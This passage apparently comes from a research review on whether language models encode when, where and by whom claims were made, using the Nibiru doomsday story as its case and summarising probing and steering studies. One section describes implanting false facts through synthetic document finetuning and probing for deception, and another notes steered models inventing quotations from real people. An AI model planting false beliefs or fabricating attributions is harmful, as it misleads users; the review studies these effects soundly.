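Feuerstein and colleagues worked with longer texts and a simpler method. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and had access only to that final vector. Their results are therefore about what such a model puts out, and say little about the layers inside it. They chose K pairs of texts, each with one text from early in the period and one from late in it, and added up the differences between their vectors:

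d = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

score(c) = (c · d) / (‖c‖ ‖d‖)

In each pair, p₁ and p₂ are the vectors of the two texts, and c is the vector of a text to be placed in time. The score is the cosine of the angle between c and d, and it is high when c is more like the first text of the pairs than the second. Only the choice of pairs is fitted, so the method is far less able to memorise dates than a probe with thousands of coefficients.

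They ranked State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 by this score and compared the ranking with the true order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = 2(C − D) / (n(n − 1))

C is the number of pairs of speeches in the right order, D the number in the wrong order, and n the number of speeches. With three seed pairs, the better of the two main models scored 0.79 on all the speeches, 0.87 on those by Republican presidents and 0.71 on those by Democrats. A τ of 0.87 means that about 93 percent of pairs are in the right order, but this score is less impressive than it sounds. Assuming one speech a year, the Republican set has sixteen speeches by four presidents, and six of those speeches were seeds. A method that only identified the president, and so put the presidents in the right order but each president's speeches in random order, would score about 0.69.

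The results on the second dataset are harder to explain this way. It covers every day from May 2020 to October 2025, with each day's articles from a newspaper's world section averaged into one vector. The ranking worked well here too, even when the score excluded the seed days. It also worked when Feuerstein and colleagues picked the seed days at random, as long as they put the earlier ones in the early set. It worked much less well when they assigned days to the sets without regard to date.

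The method could order days between its seeds but not days outside them. An axis built from nearby dates also worked better than one built from the whole period. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that they had found a local ordering produced by gradual changes in content, not a general axis of time. This fits the material, since news in 2022 had moved from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine. A text's place between those topics roughly indicates its date, but doesn't help distinguish a text from 1997 from one from 2003. The method could also be following the subject date, which coincides with the date of writing in both datasets.

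### Changing the period of a text

The experiment that comes closest to showing that a model uses the period in which a text was written deals in much longer stretches of time. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, divided English into Old (450 to 1150), Middle (1150 to 1500), Early Modern (1500 to 1700) and Modern, and did the same for Chinese. For each of the three older periods they computed a direction v in activation space. Part of it came from the average activation on real texts of the period. The rest came from text that the model had written itself while instructed to speak as someone of that time, minus the average for modern text on the same tasks. They then added the direction to the activation h as the model processed something else:

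h′ = h + λ ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The strength λ was between 0.05 and 0.15, so the change was at most 15 percent of the size of the activation.

If v carries the period of writing, adding it should make texts of that period less surprising to the model. An and colleagues computed v from four fifths of their historical texts and measured perplexity on the rest. Perplexity was generally lowest when v and the text came from the same period. Unlike the headline result, this one comes from changing the model's computation, and the texts have no single subject date that could account for the match.

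Old English, however, is almost a foreign language to a modern reader, with its own spelling and grammar. A direction that prepares the model for it may be much like one that prepares the model for Dutch. An and colleagues tried to separate style from period. They collected sentences with the same meaning in old and modern wording, found the main directions in which the sentences' activations differ, and removed these from v. They then counted how often the model mentioned people and things from after the target period. It did so slightly less often on average, but more often for the oldest period. An and colleagues acknowledge that style and period remain tied together in current models.

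These periods are far too broad for texts about Nibiru, which all date from the last few decades, because the modern period begins in 1700. Posts from 1997 and 2017 share a grammar and nearly all of their vocabulary, and a model may not have a direction for so small a difference. The method could still be applied to that difference.

### What a test of circulation date would need

The basic requirement is a set of passages written at a different date from the one they discuss, some before it and some after. Passages about the Nibiru story cover all the combinations.

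| Passage | Date of writing | Subject date |
|---|---|---|
| A post predicting the disaster of May 2003 | 1997 | 2003 |
| Morrison's page answering fears about 2012 | 2009 | 2012 |
| A believer's article on David Meade's prediction | 2017 | 2017 |
| An article recalling the panic of 2012 | 2020 | 2012 |

One could then describe a probe's predictions with a simple equation:

predicted date = a + b · (date of writing) + c · (subject date)

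In ordinary news the two dates are almost equal, so only the sum b + c matters. A probe that follows only the subject date will get the same score as one that follows only the date of writing. Their scores will differ on the passages in the table. A probe that follows the date of writing should date the first passage six years before the disaster it predicts, and the last one eight years after the panic it describes.

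Researchers would fit the probe on other claims, test it on the Nibiru texts, and compare it with a program that uses only the words. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models can write as people did in the past, includes such a program, trained to predict dates on 4,325 texts from 1700 to 2020. Its predictions can be systematically off. If it dates a passage meant to be from 1880 to 1907, researchers need to know how it dates real passages from 1880 to interpret the result. *Chronologic* therefore compares each passage with genuine ones of the same date and similar length. A test on Nibiru would need the same correction, and a predictor that can distinguish years rather than generations.

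Probing a model on passages tests whether it can date a text. To test whether it has stored the history of a claim, researchers would have to give it the claim alone, without a writer's style to go by. The probe would take the activation after a sentence like "A hidden planet will pass close to the Earth" and predict the years in which people were saying so. The controls would have to be claims on similar subjects that circulated at different times, so that the probe could not predict the date from the topic alone.

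An intervention could show whether the model uses the date it has inferred. Researchers could compute a direction from 1997 and 2017 posts on other subjects, add it as An and colleagues did, and check whether Nibiru posts from the matching year become easier to predict. They could also use the verb test. In that test, a model that has taken on the writer's point of view should continue "In 2001 there" with "will" after a post from 1997 and with "was" after an article from 2015. The passage should not mention the year being tested, because a post about 2003 already contains the right tense for 2003 and the model could copy it.

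## What models retain about how they learned something

Researchers have found traces of learning order in models' activations, as well as traces of whether an answer came from the prompt and whether somebody implanted a fact after the main training. These traces reflect how a model encountered a claim and don't show when or where people were making it. Learning order could come closer to showing this if developers trained models on text in the order people wrote it.

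### A model with a known training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, studied learning order in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They adapted facts about 16,000 famous people from an earlier study of whether models learn to trust tagged sources, and replaced each name with an alias like "sjdhf" so that the model couldn't rely on what it had already learned about the person. They then divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned the model on each group in turn, going through its data five times before moving to the next. The data consisted of questions and answers about details such as when each person was born and what they did.

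Afterwards they gave the model questions in a form it had not met in this training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and averaged the activations for each group. Call these averages c₁ to c₆. They placed them along the direction

d = average of (c₁ − c₆)

taken over two training runs and several questions. The six averages fell roughly on a straight line, in exactly the order of training. Using c₁ and c₆ to define the direction more or less guarantees that those two will be far apart, but it doesn't determine where the middle four will fall. A direction computed only from the fifth and sixth groups also put all six in order. The lines from four separate runs, each with its own aliases, were nearly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues infer that the direction probably existed in the model before they fine-tuned it, because otherwise they would have expected each run to create a different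 one.

The group averages lined up, although individual examples overlapped heavily. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could still tell the first and last groups apart with a linear probe. They fitted it to 80 percent of the aliases from those groups, and it chose the right group for more than 90 percent of the rest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neighbouring groups were harder to distinguish, especially early ones. Accuracy was about 80 percent when the aliases were more natural, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and the sentences were more varied.

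The probes scored 50 percent when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, when it had received no fine-tuning, and when the labels were random. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe reached about 85 percent even though the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. The effect didn't depend on repetition, since going once through 20 different examples per person worked as well as going five times through four.

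Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model on just two groups in succession, then fine-tuned it to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning. The model can therefore use this information in its own computation, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that models do so without such training.

The finding is harder to apply to real claims because each alias in the main experiment appeared in only one stage. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put every alias in both of two stages and varied only which questions appeared in each, probes could identify the stage of a particular question only about 60 percent of the time. Claims about Nibiru are more like this second case, because the name recurs throughout the training data while what people say about it changes.

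### Recency, repetition or familiarity

It isn't clear what the direction represents, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues ruled out the time since the model first processed a name. They trained on one of the six groups again as a seventh stage, and that group's average moved to the most recent end of the line. Sometimes the groups that had followed it also moved, and their order reversed.

Groups also moved further towards the recent end when the model trained on them 15 times instead of five. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference in training would make a heavily trained old group appear more recent than a lightly trained new one. Groups that the model had not yet trained on fell at the opposite end. A direction computed from the difference between seen and unseen groups also recovered the training order. This suggests a connection with earlier work by Ferrando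 and colleagues, who found that activations distinguish known from unknown names.

Familiarity would explain most of this, if it grows with repetition, fades as the model trains on other things, and is lowest for names the model has never processed, but it does not easily explain one result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the six-stage model for another 30 passes on all the groups mixed together, until every group was equally recent and had received the same amount of training. A probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63 percent accuracy, or 60 percent with the natural aliases. Most of the decline came in the first few passes, after which accuracy stayed roughly level. They suggest that the distinction persists because it does not interfere with the training objective. The weaker signal about particular questions did disappear after mixed training.

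A model might also make better predictions on familiar text. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a short online post, reports that a linear formula applied to Llama-3.2-1B's activations can estimate how strongly the model predicted the correct token, with an R² above 0.6 in most of the later layers. The post suggests that this could explain the training-order result if the model predicts recently learned data better.

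Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested explanations of this sort by balancing their data. They sorted examples into bins by six statistics of the activations, such as their magnitude, and discarded examples until each bin had equal numbers from the early and late groups. They did the same with seven measures of the model's output, including its confidence. At eight of the last ten token positions, probes fitted to the balanced data did about as well as probes fitted to a random sample of the same size. Balancing the probabilities of the preceding tokens, the test closest to the post's suggestion, had almost no effect at most positions. Balancing measures computed from text the model then generated lowered accuracy by several percentage points. Confidence therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the signal.

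### Why learning order is not a date

*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for comparing language models, notes that most developers randomise the order of training documents. Even a probe that perfectly recovered the order in which a model learned the documents would therefore not help date them.

Ordinary training also leaves a much fainter trace than repeated fine-tuning. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and replaced some of the original text with new documents. They matched nearly 8,000 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which had trained on the same text in the same order except at the replaced positions. Training on a new document once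 raised the probability of its tokens by about 2 percent on average, which is too little to identify most documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, the main test identified 3.8 percent of the inserted ones, and a refined version identified 8.8 percent.

The effect also fades. Documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. Yet the final effect depended only weakly on when a document had appeared, probably because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell steadily to zero over this stage. Early documents caused larger changes, which had more time to fade than the smaller changes caused by late documents. A recency signal in a real model could therefore reflect the developer's learning-rate schedule as well as the order of the documents.

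Learning order is easier to detect across many documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test for whether one model derives from another. As Potts explains in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026), the test measures the correlation between the order of the original model's training examples and the probabilities that the suspected derivative gives them. In Pythia models, the order was still detectable after another 70,000 training steps, and the signal was stronger in larger models. An earlier study, *Pythia* (2023), found that training order had little effect on which passages a model could recite word for word. The two results are compatible, because a small change in probability is rarely enough to make a model recite a passage.

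Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, compared learning order and stated dates directly. They generated records about 25,000 invented people from 2000 to 2024, such as "In 2010, John Ivy Bi was born on" followed by his birthday. Birthdays stayed the same, while employers changed every few years. They trained small models on the same records, either in order of year or shuffled. Models trained in order did well on the period they had just processed but soon lost the earlier ones, while those trained on shuffled records could answer questions about every period.

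To explain this, Zhao and Zhu measured how much a model gains from using the year:

gain = (lowest loss without the year) − (lowest loss with the year) = MI(V; Y | I)

Here I is the person and the type of fact, Y is the year, and V is the answer. MI is mutual information, which measures how much the year reveals about the answer when the person and type of fact are known. Under chronological training, successive records about John nearly always name the same employer, so over a short stretch the year adds almost no information. In shuffled data, his employers from 2004 and 2019 may appear close together, and the model needs the year to predict the right one.

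Shuffling therefore makes learning order useless for dating a claim, but makes dates in the text more useful for learning. However, every record in this comparison gave its year, while web pages often lose their dates before training. The year was also both the record's date and the year in which the fact held, so the experiment can't separate the two.

If a developer kept training a model on newer text, the order in which it learned claims could match the order in which they circulated. Zhao and Zhu tried something similar with Google's Gemma-2-9B, continuing its training on recent records in chronological order, mixed with shuffled older ones. The model's accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42 to 98 percent. This shows that it learned to give the latest answer, but not that its activations recorded when each answer was current.

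Even with yearly updates, the match would be poor. Cheng and colleagues found that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Articles about old claims would cause another problem. In the re-exposure test, training on a group again moved it to the recent end, so a 2020 article about the 2012 panic might move the Nibiru claim there too. Heavy repetition could have a similar effect. At best, the direction would show when the claim last received much attention, including from people refuting it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest using a direction found through fine-tuning to study the order of a model's original training data, but left this to future work.

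### Answers from the prompt and answers from the weights

A chatbot that has Morrison's NASA page in its prompt may answer a question about Nibiru from the page or from what it learned in training. Several groups have looked for a record of which source it used.

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as a statement that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, followed by a query about his citizenship. They labelled the answer as coming from the prompt if the model completed the query with "Japan", and as coming from the weights if it gave its original answer. They then trained probes to predict these labels on some groups of relations, such as products and their makers, and tested them on other groups that had no people, places or answers in common with the first.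 The best probe was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. As a control, they probed the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false information, and accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

These probes may have learned how the model resolves a conflict, since every prompt contained one. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) raised this objection in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* and built a dataset without conflicts. They first tested whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without reading it. They removed the name from the passage if the model could recall it, so that the answer had to come from the weights, and otherwise left it in, so that the answer had to come from the passage. They scored their probes by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect probe. The best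 scored 0.96. Classifiers that used only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording partly revealed which source the answer came from. On prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues, a linear version of the new probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, while the older probes scored 0.64 to 0.76.

This design has its own confounds. In the training data, answers that had to come from the prompt always appeared there, and answers that had to come from the weights were always familiar to the model. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting a repeated name or a familiar one. To test for repetition, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated paragraph. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72 percent and a nonlinear probe's to 54 percent, so repetition explains some of the performance. To test for familiarity, they used questions that a model could answer from either source. The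 probe classified 87 percent of these answers as coming from the prompt, which a detector of familiar names would not do. But they had no independent record of which source the model had used, so they can't show that the probe was right.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested what determines a model's report of where its answer came from. As a model processes text, it stores vectors for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers had four models answer a question with a document in the prompt, then changed some of these vectors before asking where the answer had come from. Deleting or replacing the vectors for the document never changed the report in the main experiment. They then copied in the vectors for the question and answer from another run with the same question and answer but a different document. The report always changed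 to match the one from that run.

The models were therefore drawing on a trace left from when they produced the answer, not checking the answer against the document again. In two of the models, Afendulev and colleagues found directions in the stored vectors that reversed at least 98.9 percent of the models' reports of their source, while random directions reversed at most 1.1 percent. Applying the same directions while the model was answering changed which source it used in 51 to 85 percent of cases. The experiment included only runs in which the model had at first answered and reported its source as expected, so it doesn't show how accurate such reports usually are. It also doesn't show whether the trace records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it.

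All these experiments treat the weights as a single source. A model that said from memory that Nibiru is a hidden planet would get the same label whether it had learned the claim from ZetaTalk or from NASA's summary of the story.

### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also implant a false fact in a model and check whether the model's activations distinguish it from ordinary knowledge. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of implanting the fact. The first was to state it in a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly alters selected weights to replace one association with another. The third was *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model on articles, textbook passages and other documents that another model has written as if the fact were true. For each fact, the researchers used 40,000 of these documents mixed with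 as many ordinary web pages.

The experiments used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept them, except for some of the most implausible ones. Later, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents with the relevant fact in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models still abandoned the false facts when challenged repeatedly.

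Slocum and colleagues then fitted a probe to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, and applied it to the implanted facts. It usually classified facts implanted through prompts and synthetic documents as true, and the correct facts they replaced as false. The most implausible facts were the main exception.

Slocum and colleagues got a different result from a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They fitted a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because the training data included true implanted facts, the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact was implanted. It still identified most of the false facts, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions were implanted through synthetic documents, where the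 probe missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five false but conceivable events from before that date.

When Slocum and colleagues removed the true implanted facts from the probe's training data, some of the false events it had missed became easier to detect. This suggests that the activations held traces of how the model had learned those events. The traces may come from the style of the training documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues therefore caution that a difference in activations does not show that the model disbelieves a fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model might be playing a role in which the fact is true, and that researchers have no special method for ruling this out with implanted facts.

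Each set of synthetic documents took the form of many separate publications but came from one invented account, similar to how the Nibiru story spread. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the models applied the facts so widely. If web text works the same way, a claim that many sites retell in different words could become well established in a model even when all the retellings lead back to one person.

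## Online communities and political camps in activations

Researchers have searched activations for the political camp behind a text more often than for the forum or website it came from. Political camp is a much broader category than source community, and the Nibiru story has no obvious place on a scale from liberal to conservative. But US politics is convenient to study because politicians' votes give each of them a measured position. The experiments also test whether a model connects who is speaking with what that person is likely to say, which representing provenance requires too.

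### Lawmakers and news outlets

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three chat models for statements by the president and everyone who served in the US Congress of 2019 to 2021, 552 politicians in all. Each prompt covered one politician and began the answer with "In 2019", the name and "said that". Kim and colleagues saved the output of every attention head after "said that" and fitted a separate ridge probe to each head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists compute this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

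They fitted the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured performance with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads gave 0.87 for Llama-2-7b-chat, and nonlinear probes did no better overall. The correlation was about 0.15 with shuffled scores.

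Much of the 0.87 could come from telling the two parties apart. If the parties were equal in size and their members' scores did not overlap, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach 0.75. To reach 0.87, it would also have to order the members within each party moderately well.

To test whether the models had simply memorised the politicians' scores, which are public, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts that named one of 400 news outlets followed by "reported that". The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by politically mixed panels of analysts. News outlets have no voting records, so the probes must be detecting something that applies to both politicians and outlets. It could still be fairly simple, such as how often each name appears near the word "conservative".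 A comparison with fixed word vectors, like the one Barenholtz made for dates, would show how much such associations explain.

Kim and colleagues also changed the heads' outputs as the models wrote short essays:

x′ = x + α · σ · θ

Here, x is a head's output, θ is its probe's coefficients, σ is how much that output usually varies, and α sets the direction and strength of the change. The researchers generated 1,134 essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay, after a check showed that its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people. When the researchers changed at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the slant was 0.61 for Llama-2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. The models therefore use this information when they write.

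All of these prompts name the speaker or outlet, or ask for the model's own opinion, so they test only whether the model can infer views from a known source. They don't test whether it can infer the source from a claim, which is what identifying a claim's provenance requires.

### A partisan direction in tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, took that opposite step with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. When asked for the party of a tweet's author, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 64.4 percent of the time. Tam also trained a probe on each layer's activation at the last token of the tweet. Tam scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, so guessing scores 0.5. The first five layers scored between 0.53 and 0.70, and layer 18 scored 0.935 on tweets not used to fit the probe.

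The probe's AUC can't be compared directly with the accuracy of the model's answers. But if each party's scores follow a bell curve, the AUC that Tam reports at layer 18 corresponds to an accuracy of a little over 80 percent, which is higher than that of the model's answers. The party is therefore easier to decode from the activations than to get by asking the model, although the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled tweets.

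To find out what the probe was detecting, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few features from a large dictionary. Of the ten features that contributed most to the prediction, five each responded almost entirely to tweets from a single party. One responded to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and energy, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. So the probe partly detects which subjects each party tends to tweet about. It may also have learned to recognise individual politicians, since Tam does not mention reserving all the tweets of some politicians for the test.

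Tam then pushed the activations at layer 18 along the partisan direction, by 15 to 30 percent of their size, and had the model complete 150 prompts. With a leftward push, the model continued "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" with a favourable study by the Economic Policy Institute. With a rightward push, it continued with an unfavourable study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Asked about the American Dream, the model wrote about a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates when pushed left and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* when pushed right. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real people. Tam concludes that the direction encodes "who says what and for which side".

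This result comes closest to provenance in the work on politics, because changing one direction changes both the claims and the names attached to them. The match is imperfect, since pushing rightward on repealing Obamacare produced a list of medical associations that oppose repeal, and pushing leftward on enlarging the Supreme Court produced text in which Barack Obama calls enlargement a grave threat. Tam tested only one model. Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, that describing political opinion with a single axis can confound different concepts.

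### Adding 4chan to the training data

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much text from each forum went into most commercial models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount by training their own models. They took about 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model in which 4chan made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the text.

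They expected the extra posts to give toxicity a more distinct place in the model's activations. A network has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so some features must share directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 1 means that another feature lies along the same line, and 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Adding examples of them reduced the difference.

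In the full-sized experiment, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether people had judged a text to be toxic. The probes' average accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the one with none, but more heads had very accurate probes, and steering depends on those heads. The table shows the toxicity of the models' text, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the researchers steered 30 heads away from toxicity.

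| Training text | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| 10 percent 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic without steering and much less toxic with it. Strong steering also worsened its predictions of ordinary text more than the other model's. When 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

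None of this shows that the model represents 4chan as a source. The probes learned from toxicity labels on texts from a separate dataset, and abuse and 4chan were so closely correlated in the model's training data that a single direction could represent both. To separate them, researchers could train a probe to distinguish polite 4chan posts from polite posts on other forums, then test it on abusive posts from both. The study does suggest that, if its findings about toxicity also hold for source communities, removing conspiracy forums from the training data will make the model less able to recognise what their members say.

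### Beliefs that come in bundles

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose. One version learned right-leaning answers, which favoured free markets, and another left-leaning ones. The instructions for writing the answers forbade any mention of parties or politicians. Graham and colleagues then asked both versions about other subjects, and had a model score the political slant of each answer from 0 to 1. For each question they computed

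shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

On subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, the left-leaning version moved 0.17 to the left on average and the right-leaning one 0.19 to the right. Scores from three other companies' models agreed almost perfectly. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Answers that preferred country music to pop, or the reverse, had a similar effect. In Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model, the shifts were only 0.09 and 0.04.

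The weighted average over possible sources could explain why fine-tuning a model on free-market answers also changes its predictions about policing, even though no training example mentions policing. Fine-tuning makes the model treat people who give free-market answers as more likely sources, which raises their p(z), and those people also tend to have certain opinions about policing. This works only if the model already stores opinions grouped by who holds them.

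Some results fit particular kinds of people better than a single left-right scale. Graham and colleagues trained one version to answer music questions like a snobbish lover of classical music, and it moved right on some subjects but left on the environment. The right-leaning economics version adopted racial theories phrased in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. Graham and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism. Part of the effect looks shallower, because the right-leaning versions also chose "right" a little more often than before when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, and the left-leaning ones chose it less often.

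The experiment closest to the Nibiru case used 100 questions about food safety. Training the model on pseudoscientific answers raised its average credulity score from about 0.1 to almost 1 on health, history and the weather. Training another version on accurate answers written in the tone of a wellness magazine still raised the score by 0.48 on health and 0.38 on history. That version moved towards the beliefs of people who write in that tone without being trained on false claims. But the score also rose by 0.27 on questions meant as neutral controls, so some of the rise may reflect a change of tone that the scoring model wrongly scored as credulity.

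A model could store the fact that distrust of vaccines often goes with belief in a hidden planet without storing where or when anyone expressed either belief. It might not even represent the people who hold both, because claims that appear on the same pages could become linked directly. One way to test whether a model represents communities rather than just links between claims would be to fine-tune it on one of a community's claims, then ask about another that members hold but rarely mention on the same page.

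### What models can predict about people and forums

A model that stores such bundles should be able to guess people's politics from what they write about other things. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested this on 3,511 Debate.org users, who had stated their party, and 1,992 Reddit users. They labelled the Reddit users by whether their comments were popular in a conservative subreddit (forum) or a Democratic one. They combined each Reddit user's comments from the same subreddit into one text.

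GPT-4o inferred people's political leaning from single texts with an F1 score of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Supervised classifiers trained on the same kind of text scored 0.61 and 0.58. The model did much better when Lee and colleagues combined its most confident guesses about each person. On Reddit texts outside politics, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.80, and it stayed high after they removed texts that a classifier had flagged as possibly political. Texts about religion and economics were more informative than those about sport or fashion, and some of the words that indicated political leaning were names such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

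Combining guesses improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel. If each guess is right 61 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 15 guesses is right 81 percent of the time. This is useful for profiling a person who has left many comments, but a question about provenance often starts from one claim.

Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, found a similar difference for communities. They collected 9,947 comments from 207 subreddits on news articles about Covid-19 from 2020, then had two Gemini models write a comment on each article. When the prompt named the subreddit, the models generally reflected overall differences between communities better, such as which ones were more negative on average, but they improved little on single posts. The share of comments with the right attitude (positive, negative or neutral) went from 0.63 to 0.62 for Gemini 2.5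 Pro and from 0.59 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Members of a forum disagree with one another, so even the most popular real comment on each post scored only 0.68 by the same measure, while tones picked at random scored 0.40. There was more room for improvement in ranking the posts from worst to best received, where the name raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the real reactions from 0.13 to 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the most popular comment. For the same model, the name improved the match in tone for 95 subreddits but worsened it for 75.

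Models did worse on *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether they recognise what a forum values. It uses 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5 percent by votes in their forum and half from the bottom 70 percent. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.58 when it saw only the comment. Adding the forum's name and description raised this to 0.61, and adding the parent comment as well raised it to 0.62. A much smaller network trained on votes from the same forum reached 0.74. With simple prompts, the chat models missed more than 80 percent of the comments members valued. GPT-4o often rejected short jokes and swearing that members liked.

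The chat models that Goyal and colleagues tested are much less capable than current ones, and the comments date from 2016 and 2017. Votes also depend on how early a comment appears. More importantly, a model could be bad at predicting which jokes a forum enjoys and still know which claims circulate there, and neither benchmark measures that knowledge directly.

### Style, topic and the claim itself

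Even if probes can identify communities from activations, they might be relying only on the wording of the text. The layers where they succeed provide some evidence about this. Poliakov and Shvai attribute the success of their news-source probe in the first few layers to the source's name, which appeared verbatim in the question for 95.4 percent of question-source pairs. The political probes did best much deeper in the network. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) prompted models to take liberal or conservative viewpoints and found that representations matching the viewpoint appeared only in the second half of the layers.

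The layer at which a probe succeeds doesn't by itself show how much the probe relies on surface wording. Tam read the activation at the last token, which in the first layers can include little information from the earlier words. A probe there could fail even if the tweet named the author's party at the start. Poliakov and Shvai's best probes averaged the activations of all the tokens, so they had access to every word even in the first layer. A classifier that only counts the words in Tam's tweets would better measure how well the wording alone predicts party.

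Surface features of a post reveal a good deal about which online forum it came from. *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016) found that the best model for telling Reddit communities apart used very few actual words and relied mostly on patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Masking the names and jargon in a post would therefore leave much of its style intact. Style also varies with the setting. In *Among Us*, Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise users of conspiracy forums from what they wrote in ordinary subreddits, and classifiers made for one subreddit outperformed general ones by up to 17 percentage points.

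Topic can also help a probe identify the community a text came from. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found that activations separate questions about law, medicine, mathematics and the humanities. A probe could use the same kind of information to separate a doomsday forum from a cooking forum, but it would confuse the doomsday forum with an astronomy forum that discusses the same topics.

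So a probe that assigns a ZetaTalk page to ZetaTalk may be relying on Lieder's style, the topic, or the claim. Only reliance on the claim would show that the model links it to the people who make it. The experiments above don't test whether a model makes this link when somebody states the claim in neutral words.

A paraphrase control would test it. Researchers would first train a probe to distinguish several communities, using posts that don't mention the claims in the test. They would then have people who don't know the origin of each claim rewrite it in several plain versions, without names, slang or dates. The test would also need claims from different communities on the same topic. The Nibiru claim has a good partner in Planet Nine, which some astronomers have proposed to explain the orbits of distant objects:

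- "A large unseen planet will pass close to the Earth."
- "A large unseen planet orbits far beyond Neptune."

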